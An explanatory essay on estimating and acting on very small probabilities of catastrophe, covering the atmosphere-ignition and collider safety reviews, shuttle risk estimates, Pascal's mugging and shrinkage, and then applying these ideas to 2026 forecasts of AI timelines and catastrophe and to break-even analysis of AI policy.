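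The procedure also takes far more work than applying a decision rule. It requires building a model of the whole system, running it many times for each plan, and bringing the people responsible together to review the results. In this case the US National Science Foundation funded the research. That effort makes sense for a water system that will cost billions of dollars over several decades. For a single licence, where even a perfect test of the design would be worth only about 1, the authority would do better to spend an afternoon asking its engineers how the plant might fail and whether a cheap sensor would give enough warning.

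## Handling very small probabilities of very large losses

If an accident costs 100 and the licensing authority overlooks a cause that has a one in a million chance, it underestimates the expected loss by only 0.0001. Suppose instead that an accident would destroy a nearby city, at a cost of 2 billion. The break-even probability for the safeguard falls to one in a billion, and the authority now underestimates the expected loss by 2,000 if it overlooks the same cause. That is a thousand times the price of the safeguard.

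There will never be enough clean deployments to correct such an error. The officials would need about a billion to bring their estimate down to one in a billion under the uniform prior, and about half a billion under the Jeffreys prior. So a probability that small must come mostly from a theoretical argument, which may be wrong.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is the probability of a disaster *if the argument behind the calculation is sound*. The probability of the disaster, X, also has to include the case where the argument is flawed:

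P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an engineer calculates a one in a million chance that the plant will destroy the city. The officials think there is a 1% chance that her argument has a serious flaw, and a 5% chance of disaster if it does. The total probability of disaster is then 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about one in 2,000. Nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw, so the total would still be about one in 2,000 if she refined her calculation and got one in a billion.

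The correction matters only when the calculated risk is tiny. If she had calculated 10%, the same allowance would change it to 9.95%. The correction also nearly always raises a tiny estimate, because there is little room between that estimate and zero.

To judge how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues looked at error rates in scientific publishing and medicine. One statistical model suggests that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time. These rates are only a rough guide, since many errors don't change a conclusion and many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues recommend asking separately whether the theory, the model and the calculation are sound. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old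 was wrong because his theory left out heat from radioactivity, which nobody yet knew about. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is harder to estimate. A flaw in a safety argument removes a reason for thinking the plant safe but doesn't make the plant dangerous, so the officials have to fall back on the probability of disaster they would have assumed without the argument, which is a prior. If they had put that at one in 10,000 instead of 5%, the total would have been about one in 500,000. The officials therefore still have to choose a prior, though the formula shows where it enters the calculation.

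A second argument can greatly reduce the total probability. If it also has a 1% chance of a flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments are flawed is one in 10,000, and the total probability drops from one in 2,000 to about one in 170,000. The reduction is smaller if both arguments rely on the same physics or data.

### Igniting the atmosphere

By 1942, physicists working towards the first atomic bomb had considered that its heat might start a fusion reaction in the air that would spread without limit and end life on Earth. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts that Robert Oppenheimer's concern led several scientists to work on the calculations. Hans Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Edward Teller's first attempt. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Teller, Emil Konopinski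 and Cloyd Marvin then found no danger even at very generous estimates of the bomb's temperature.

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) describes the report by Konopinski and his colleagues, which gave no numerical probability. They thought it unreasonable to expect a chain reaction, but mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had allowed for, and they recommended further work.

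The number came from Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported an interview in which he said he would have stopped the tests if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. (Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as one in three million, nine times smaller.) When Kent asked Bethe about it in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

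If Buck's account is right, Compton set a limit of three in a million on the risk of ending humanity and approved the test because the risk was just below it. Setting a limit was sensible, but this one was high, since a risk of that size meant about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of about 2.3 billion people. Compton also told Buck that accepting Nazi rule would be better than risking the end of humanity, which is hard to reconcile with accepting a risk of almost three in a million.

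Bethe had better grounds for confidence, because he thought no bomb could produce the conditions the reaction needed. But that conclusion also depended on a model. In 1954 the Los Alamos designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. An error of that size would not have ignited the air, but it suggests that one in a million is much too low a probability for a flaw in such work.

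### Collider safety reviews

One public fear in 1999 was that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a new particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, might produce a *strangelet*, a clump of hypothetical matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think this impossible, but two groups, led by Wit Busza and Arnon Dar, also looked for evidence that didn't depend on those reasons alone. Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, yet the Moon has survived and stars don't explode unusually often. The groups used these facts to calculate upper limits on the risk. Kent multiplied those limits by the world's population of 6 billion to get upper limits on the expected number of deaths.

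| Limit | Chance of catastrophe in ten years | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Busza's group, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Dar's group, main result | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Busza's group, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| The same, in the first version of their paper | 1 in 10,000 | 600,000 |

Busza's group had said that the last of these limits still left "a comfortable margin of error". Alvaro de Rujula, who led a panel at the European laboratory CERN, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the population. Kent answers that nobody would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and that a gamble with the same expected number of deaths is at least as bad.

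The limit is only an upper bound, and Kent accepts that the true risk may well be zero. His test is whether you would go ahead if the true risk were equal to the limit. That test is right for someone who relies on the limit alone, but too strict for someone who also finds the theoretical arguments convincing. Kent deliberately didn't assess those arguments.

After Kent complained, Busza's group removed the reassuring language from their risk assessment and said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. As Kent understands it, the US government had already authorised the experiments, partly on the basis of the first version. He knew of no attempt to seek authorisation again, and Brookhaven ran the collider.

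The safety case did turn out to have a flaw. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. When they corrected for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. This supports Ord and colleagues' point about how easily experts can miss a flaw, but it also shows that the risk can remain tiny after someone finds one.

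In 2008 CERN was about to start the Large Hadron Collider, and some people feared that it would create black holes that would swallow the Earth. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments against this, each meant to hold if the ones before it failed. Any black holes the collider made would be tiny and should evaporate. If they didn't evaporate, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced black holes like them that got stuck in the Earth without destroying it. If they neither evaporated nor kept a charge, any that could swallow the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

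This is much better protection than one long argument. But *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano later spoke of probabilities below 10^(−40). No argument can justify an overall probability that low, because the chance of a mistake in the argument is so much larger.

Ord and colleagues calculated that if society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety case had only a one in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the probability of disaster given a flaw would still have to be below 0.15% for the risk to be acceptable. They thought it overly bold to assume so low a figure without a substantive argument. Their view seems too pessimistic for disasters that need several unproven things to be true at once. The strangelet disaster needs five by Kent's count, so a prior far below 0.15% would be reasonable. CERN went ahead without an analysis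 of this kind.

Kent also derived a limit from existing policy. British rules for nuclear waste allow a risk of about one in a million per year of killing a handful of people. Scaled by the number of deaths, the limit for killing everyone is about 10^(−15) per year. No single argument could show that a risk is so low, because the chance that the argument itself is flawed would be too high. His practical advice, which is easier to follow, is to agree on the acceptable risk well before the experiment and to include experts who have no stake in it.

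### The space shuttle

NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman reported these estimates in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, which he wrote for the commission that investigated the destruction of *Challenger* in January 1986, on the shuttle program's 25th flight. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) traces where the numbers came from.

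| Study | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| J. H. Wiggins Co., 1979–82 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 for a launch | Other solid-fuel rockets had failed 1 time in 34 to 1 time in 59, but NASA's committee chose lower figures by "engineering judgment" |
| Teledyne, 1983 | About 1 in 100 for the boosters | The boosters' track record |
| NASA's Johnson Space Center, 1985 | 1 in 100,000 for a fracture in a booster's case or joints | A rating of "remote" on a worksheet |
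| Planning Research Corp., 1988 | 1 in 78 from launch to release of the payload | A new analysis after *Challenger* |

NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68. If the chance of loss on each mission had been 1 in 100,000, the probability of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 100, it would have been 39%.

In 1986 the managers could point to 24 flights without a loss. But a vehicle with a 1 in 100 risk of loss per flight would get through 24 flights 79% of the time, so that record was only weak evidence for their figure over the engineers'. The managers also misread other evidence from the flights. Hot gas had partly eroded the rubber seals in the boosters, in one case to a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not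 meant the seals to erode at all, so any erosion was a warning. Near misses like this are often the best data available on rare disasters.

The formula for flawed arguments would have helped the managers even if they had trusted their own number. If they had allowed a 10% chance that it was wrong and used the engineers' 1 in 100 in that case, they would have estimated the risk at about 1 in 1,000. They kept launching, and NASA's chief engineer still defended 1 in 100,000 before Congress five weeks after the accident.

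NASA had a reason to distrust such calculations. During the Apollo programme, a General Electric study gave less than a 5% chance of landing a man on the moon and returning him safely. NASA's head feared the damage this number could do and ended the work. In *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, Jones considers that decision the fundamental cause of the shuttle accidents. But Jones overlooks how wrong the estimate was. Apollo crews landed on six of their seven attempts, and all seven crews came home. The managers had good reason to reject the number, but they should have kept collecting the data that could have produced a better one.

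The engineers may have been too optimistic as well. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, reports a later reconstruction that put the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. If the risk was 1 in 12 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 12%, so either NASA had been lucky or hindsight made the reconstruction too pessimistic.

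Benjamin and colleagues suggest multiplying the calculated risk of a complex new system by about five if it is built under time pressure, and by up to ten in extreme cases. Nuclear reactors fit this pattern, with three core-melt accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years by 2012, four times the rate that the first full study had predicted. A multiplier works well when the calculated risk is around 1 in 100 and the analysis covers the main dangers. But multiplying a one in a billion risk by five gives one in 200 million, and a flaw in the argument could easily make the true figure thousands of times higher. For very small probabilities, it is therefore safer to add an allowance for such flaws than to multiply.

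### Pascal's mugging

All three cases suggest taking small risks more seriously, but it is hard to say where to stop. Suppose the authority gets a letter claiming, without evidence, that the plant will cause a loss of 10^15 units unless the authority requires the safeguard. The officials put the chance that the claim is true at one in a trillion, but that still gives an expected loss of 1,000, so they should pay 2 for the safeguard. If they lower the probability to 10^(−20), the writer can send another letter claiming a loss of 10^30.

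Philosophers call this *Pascal's mugging*, after a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky in which a stranger extracts money with a wild threat. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers it as an objection to acting on tiny probabilities, since anyone could then block almost anything by claiming a big enough disaster. It replies that the objection is irrelevant to the danger from AI, because the claimed probabilities there are far from tiny. The shuttle engineers could fairly have given the same reply, but it doesn't help with the letter.

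Ord and colleagues discuss a similar worry, that their formula might forbid dropping a pencil because nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. They answer that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. The letter is a little harder to deal with because it is at least slight evidence in one direction. Still, it gives the officials no reason to believe in a loss of 10^30 rather than 10^15, and the probability they assign should fall as the claimed loss grows. If the probability falls more slowly than the claimed loss grows, the expected loss will still increase with the size of the claim.

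Suppose the officials consider a series of ever larger disasters, where the nth has probability 2^(−n) and a loss of 4^n. The nth disaster adds 2^n to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit as they include more disasters. Their answer therefore depends on where they stop, and is 2,046 after ten disasters and about 2 million after twenty.

Solomonoff's prior makes this problem unavoidable for many ways of valuing outcomes. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves that, under priors of this kind, expected utilities converge for a computable utility function only if the function is bounded, meaning that every outcome's utility lies between two fixed limits. The proof uses the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs. As n increases, this number grows faster than any computable function, because a short program can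 produce a gigantic number. The proof then constructs a series of hypotheses whose utilities grow as quickly as this number, and so faster than their probabilities can shrink.

de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to an agent that chooses a policy and values the sequence of things it perceives. If its utility is computable and unbounded, it can't use expected utility to choose between policies at all. The agent could escape by considering fewer hypotheses, or by using a utility function that nobody can compute. de Blanc thinks the simplest solution may be to bound it.

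### Capping losses or ignoring tiny probabilities

If the authority never counted a loss as more than 100 billion, a letter with a one in a trillion chance of being true could add at most 0.1 to its expected loss, however large the loss it described. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises another reason for such limits, given by the economist Robert Aumann. If utility had no upper limit, then for any chance above zero, some prize would be good enough that you should give up a long and happy life for that chance of winning it. The paper replies that a long and happy life might have infinite value. But then the slightest increase in your chance of having one would outweigh any finite benefit, so you could not justify crossing a road to buy an ice cream.

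The main objection to a cap is that it makes the worst disasters count equally. An authority with this cap would pay nothing to turn a loss of 100 trillion into one of 100 billion. A smoother limit, under which each further death counts a little less than the one before, only makes the problem more gradual. It also contradicts the principle in Kent's argument that N deaths are at least N times as bad as one. Anyone who accepts the cap therefore has to say at what point additional deaths start to matter less.

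Another remedy is to treat very small probabilities as zero. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested doing so below 1 in 10,000. The authority might choose a threshold of one in a million, which would let it ignore the letter. However, the result depends on how it divides up the risks. If the pump and the valve each have a 0.7 in a million chance of destroying the city, it would ignore both if it considered them separately, but together they have a 1.4 in a million chance and an expected loss of 2,800. Repetition causes the same problem. An authority that ignored a one in two million risk at each of ten million deployments should expect five disasters.

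A threshold also discards small probabilities that people know precisely. The chance of matching six numbers drawn from 49 is about one in 14 million, so a lottery that sold 28 million tickets would probably have to pay at least one jackpot and would need to set aside money for it.

### The optimiser's curse and shrinkage

The problem with the letter is the lack of evidence for its number, and neither a cap nor a threshold accounts for that. Statisticians developed a method that does, originally for much more ordinary estimates.

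Suppose the authority is choosing among ten safety projects. All are worthless, but its estimates of their value have random errors with a standard deviation of 10. On average, the project that looks best will appear to be worth about 15. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest is the one with the largest upward error. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimiser's curse* in 2006. It affects estimates of risk too, because a developer who chooses the design with the lowest calculated risk will tend to choose one whose risk the engineers underestimated. Long shots are especially likely to rank first, because their estimates have the largest errors.

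The remedy is *shrinkage*, which means moving each estimate towards the prior according to how unreliable it is. If the prior for a project's value is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and the estimate x has an error with standard deviation e, Bayes' rule gives an expected value of

x × s² / (s² + e²)

With s = 1, an estimate of 10 with an error of 10 becomes 10 × 1/101, or about 0.1. An estimate of 2 with an error of 1 becomes 1.0, so the second project is about ten times better, although its original estimate was only a fifth as large. If the error is always as large as the estimate, bigger claims end up worth less. For example, an estimate of 100 with an error of 100 shrinks to 0.01. This adjustment suits the letter because nothing supports the number in it.

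The formula for flawed arguments raises a calculated risk of one in a billion towards what the officials would have believed without the calculation, just as shrinkage lowers an estimate of 10 towards zero. So a person can consistently distrust both a physicist's calculated risk of 10^(−40) and a stranger's threat of a loss of 10^30.

The main objection to shrinkage is that the answer depends on how much probability the prior gives to extreme values. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 gives a true value above 10 a probability of less than 10^(−23), so using it practically rules out anything very important. Suppose a careful study produces an estimate of 100 with an error of 10. Under that prior, the estimate shrinks to 1. But if the officials had allowed a 1% chance that the project came from a much wider curve, with a standard deviation of 100, the estimate would shrink only to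 99. The officials can't learn from ordinary projects whether to make that allowance, because nearly all of those projects look the same under both priors.

For the original estimate of 10 with an error of 10, however, the same allowance changes the answer only from 0.10 to 0.12. A large estimate based on weak evidence shrinks almost to nothing under either prior, so the officials can ignore the letter without choosing between the priors. But shrinkage requires a prior under which the expected loss is finite, so someone who used Solomonoff's prior with unlimited losses would still need a cap.

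## Setting probabilities for decisions about advanced AI

Estimates of the probability of catastrophe from advanced AI are rarely as small as one in a trillion. They range from well under 1% to more than 50%, even though many of the people who give them have read the same arguments. A government deciding whether to restrict AI development faces the licensing authority's problem on a larger scale, because the break-even probability may lie within that range.

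### Forecasts of when AI will match experts

The danger from AI depends partly on how soon it becomes much more capable, and two groups that regularly forecast this give very different dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

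In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

Because these dates assume that AGI arrives this century, they make it look closer than the panel thinks it is. Multiplying by 80% gives a chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so AGI becomes more likely than not only in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, since medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.)

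The AI Futures Project, a small research group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a different milestone, the *Automated Coder*. An AI company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, the group's forecasts moved slightly earlier again, and a third member, Brendan Halstead, gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030.

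Part of the gap exists because the forecasters were answering different questions. An AI that can replace programmers at one company may still be far from outperforming lawyers, accountants and doctors. The AI Futures Project also clarified in August that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, whereas FRI's panel had to allow for new laws and other obstacles. This matters to a government considering a slowdown, because the faster forecasts leave out the effect of any such policy.

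But much of the gap is real. The AI Futures Project also forecasts an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, roughly as demanding a standard as FRI's AGI. A reader of the August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), pointed out that Kokotajlo's median for this was less than two and a half years away, which means early 2029 at the latest. FRI's median expert gives AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by a date ten years later. The same reader noticed that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts had not moved closer together, although the two share a model and most of their evidence. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

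The August update includes a model that anyone can work through by hand. Let *u* be the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, and assume that *u* − 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo puts *u* at 2 today, the doubling time at five months and the speed-up from an Automated Coder at 20. So *u* − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. That is 21 months. Changing one input at a time gives these dates:

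| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Automated Coder means a speed-up of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Speed-up today is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Speed-up today is 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Doubling time is ten months | 42 | February 2030 |

The date depends a lot on today's speed-up and how fast it grows, but hardly at all on where the finishing line is. The speed-up of 4 is an average from a survey of Anthropic employees, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. The speed-up of 1.04 is the low end of the range from a study by METR, which tests AI systems. METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

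Kokotajlo was struck that two other methods, one based on the length of tasks AI can do and the other on company revenue, gave nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker support than it sounds, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

The FRI panel's forecasts already look too slow on one short-range question. A model's *80% time horizon*, as measured by METR, is the time a human expert needs for software tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. When the survey opened in April, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed in May, METR had measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert expected eight hours by 2030. At the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo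 uses, the horizon would grow from 3.1 to eight hours in less than six months. This is a good reason to expect faster progress in software than the panel does, but a weaker one to expect AI to outperform professionals in every office job soon.

A looser definition can remove or reverse the disagreement. The website Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026 and defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% said AGI already exists and another 24% expected it within two years.

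### Forecasts of catastrophe

Estimates of the danger vary even more than the dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's answers from May and June. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts. In November, Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarised what 50 Nordic researchers told the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet*.

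Individuals have given figures too. Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’* quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports the view of a departing Anthropic safety researcher.

| Who | Outcome | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
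| FRI's median expert, if AI progress is slow | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| FRI's median expert, if AI progress is rapid | The same | 2100 | 10% |
| FRI's median expert | An AI-driven event kills 50 people or costs $100 billion | 2050 | 62% |
| MIT's experts, for each of 18 kinds of risk | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in damage, or comparable intangible harm | 2030 | At least 10% |
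| Three Swedish mathematics professors | Extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control | 2050 | 60–80% |
| Departing Anthropic researcher | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Soares | Humanity is gone | Ten years | Over 50% |

The professors were the most pessimistic of the Nordic researchers. Others called the risk low, and some thought too little was known to estimate it.

Few of these rows contradict each other directly, because they cover such different outcomes. The FRI and MIT surveys are the closest match, since both count $100 billion of damage. FRI's median expert gave such an event a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a 25% chance of happening by 2031, which implies about a 16% chance by 2031. If MIT's 18 kinds of risk were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85% or more. The two results are consistent only if one catastrophe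 would usually count under most of the 18 headings, or if MIT's experts were thinking largely of intangible harms such as the collapse of democratic norms. MIT also reports averages, which a few very worried experts can raise.

Disagreement about dates explains only part of the spread. In FRI's rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Someone who gives that scenario a probability *q*, and treats every other future as slow, should put the risk at 2% + 8% × *q*. Raising *q* from 10% to 60% increases the risk from 2.8% to 6.8%. Even if *q* were 100%, the risk would be 10%, far below 60%, so the professors must also disagree with FRI's median expert about what such systems would do.

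The Forecasting Research Institute published a figure in *Introducing LEAP* that readers could easily have mistaken for *q*. It reworded its description of the figure, 23% for rapid progress, after readers objected that this wasn't a probability. The question had asked what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario. An expert who is certain that 23% of her colleagues will choose it, and that they will be wrong, should answer 23% but give the scenario itself no chance.

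Some high estimates may come from a mistaken idea of modesty. titotal imagines asking a friend how likely it is that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The friend knows nothing about volcanoes, thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure of anything, and says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. But mistaken modesty can't explain the whole range of estimates about AI. In a survey that titotal describes, AI experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 billion.

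Finding the right expert wouldn't remove the uncertainty either. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) found that about half of the variation in the combined forecast came from disagreement between experts, and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. If the experts resolved all their disagreements, the forecast's standard deviation would fall by less than a third.

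### Whether governments should use the estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base costly policies on estimates like these. In their essay for AI as Normal Technology, they object that such events have no reference class, that there is no track record of forecasting them, and that nobody has a theory of how people might lose control of AI. For asteroids, by contrast, scientists can work out how often large impacts occur from the record of small ones, and can use nuclear test data to estimate how big an impact would cause a global catastrophe.

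Their objection rests on the principle that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They therefore put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, and recommend policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible. They don't object to private decision-makers using these estimates, or to forecasts of milestones such as AI's effects on jobs.

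Some forecasters reply that "negligible" is also an estimate, and one that nobody can check. In their example, one person puts the probability of extinction from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. The first gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise their extinction estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The second gives the attack an 80% chance and would raise their extinction estimate only to 10.2%. Stating these numbers makes clear what each person expects and what would change their mind.

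Giving numbers instead of just saying "very unlikely" also makes it possible to find a mistake in the example. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance she will later raise her estimate of the risk to one in a thousand must already put the risk at one in 100,000 or more, which is at least ten times the stated figure.

Forecasters also point to Metaculus, a forecasting website, where the combined estimate that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks unusual events can't have useful probabilities, but not to Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept geopolitical forecasts. In this case, people could watch the troops gather, and they learned the outcome within weeks.

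A more damaging reply is that refusing to use a number also favours one policy. One reader commented that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their view that restricting AI development would increase it. The reader agreed that policies should be worth having if the risk is negligible, but asked why they shouldn't also have to be worth having if it is high.

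This seems right. Leaving AI unrestricted amounts to acting as if the risk were below the break-even probability. A burden of proof is itself a rule for choosing when people dispute the probabilities, and this one gives more weight to developers' freedom than to the safety of people who never agreed to the risk. The principle may still be a good one for severe restrictions, but governments already make costly decisions, such as those about nuclear deterrence, without a reference class or a theory that everyone accepts.

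### Break-even risks for a cheap and a costly policy

Whether a government needs to settle the dispute depends on the policy. Suppose a policy would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cause a loss worth 20 years of world output. If the risk is p, the policy saves 0.1 × 20 × p, or 2p years of output on average. If it costs 0.5% of one year's output, it breaks even at a risk of 0.25%. If it costs 10%, it breaks even at 5%.

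We can try three rounded risk estimates from the 2022 tournament: 0.4% from the median superforecaster, 3% from the median AI expert, and 12% from the AI expert at the 75th percentile.

| Risk | Expected saving, as a share of one year's output | Policy costing 0.5% | Policy costing 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.8% | Adopt | Reject |
| 3% | 6% | Adopt | Reject |
| 12% | 24% | Adopt | Adopt |

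The government can decide on the cheap policy without resolving the forecasters' disagreement, but its decision on the costly one depends even on how it combines their estimates. If three advisers gave these figures, their average would be 5.1%, just enough to justify the costly policy. The median is 3% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 2.5%, so the government would reject the policy if it used either. If it kept the whole range from 0.4% to 12%, the worst-case and regret rules would both favour the costly policy, and E-admissibility would permit either choice.

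The size of the loss is just as open to dispute. World output is about $110 trillion a year, so 20 years of it comes to about $270,000 for each person alive. American regulators typically value preventing one expected death at more than $10 million. If the catastrophe killed everyone, a loss ten times larger would still be well below that value per person. With that larger loss, the break-even risks would be 0.025% and 0.5%, and the superforecaster's 0.4% would almost justify the costly policy.

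The calculation also assumes that the policy works. Suppose there is a 60% chance that it removes a tenth of the risk and a 40% chance that it adds a tenth, perhaps by moving development to less careful companies. On average it then removes only 2% of the risk, so the break-even risks rise to 1.25% and 25%. The policy with the 25% break-even risk is then not worth adopting at any of the three estimates, and the other is not worth adopting at the lowest.

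The effect of a policy is also harder to estimate than the risk itself. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that companies try to make AI systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions. This makes it unclear what would happen without safety work, so researchers lack a clear baseline for judging a policy. Climate scientists, by contrast, can describe fairly well what emissions would be if nobody tried to reduce them.

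Conditional forecasts may not solve this problem, because they can overstate how much a policy would reduce the risk. FRI's median expert puts the risk at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, a difference of four-fifths. But progress might be slow because powerful AI turned out to be very hard to build, in which case the systems would be less dangerous. A law that slowed progress wouldn't make them any harder to build, so it might reduce the risk by much less than four-fifths.

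Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* draws the same distinction between conditional and causal questions. It reports that by November 2026 AI systems equalled or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. However, they did significantly worse on conditional questions when FRI tested them about a year earlier. The experts interviewed thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on such questions but would gradually improve. Governments can now get good forecasts cheaply, but mostly on questions whose answers don't show what a policy would achieve.

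### How much evidence to wait for

A government could wait for better evidence before it adopts the costly policy, but it may then find itself unprepared. If it acts early, it may impose measures that turn out to be useless. The *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called this an "evidence dilemma" in January 2025.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in 2025 that demanding too much evidence leads governments to neglect some risks altogether. They compared such demands with the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries' calls for more research, which delayed regulation for years. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, writing in *Science* that year, put more emphasis on evidence-based policy, but they also wanted governments to help produce the evidence, for instance by protecting outside researchers who test AI systems.

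The government can calculate the value of waiting. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.4% or 12%, and the government could find out which by waiting. Adopting the costly policy now saves 12.4% of a year's output on average and costs 10%, a net gain of 2.4%. If the government waited, it would adopt the policy only if the risk turned out to be 12%. It would then gain 14% half the time, or 7% on average.

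So waiting is better if the policy would lose none of its effect in the meantime. But a delayed policy may achieve less, because companies will have built and released the systems it was meant to control. If the policy keeps a fraction x of its effect, waiting gains half of 24x − 10, which is more than the 2.4 gained by acting now only if x is above 62%. A government should therefore wait if delay would remove less than about 38% of the policy's effect, and otherwise act now.

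This assumes that the evidence will arrive, which is doubtful. The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration found no question whose answer was expected to settle much of the disagreement by 2030. The measures that both groups of researchers favour look better than waiting or adopting the costly policy alone. Requiring companies to disclose test results and report incidents costs little enough to be justified even if the risk is low, and it makes useful evidence more likely to arrive in time.

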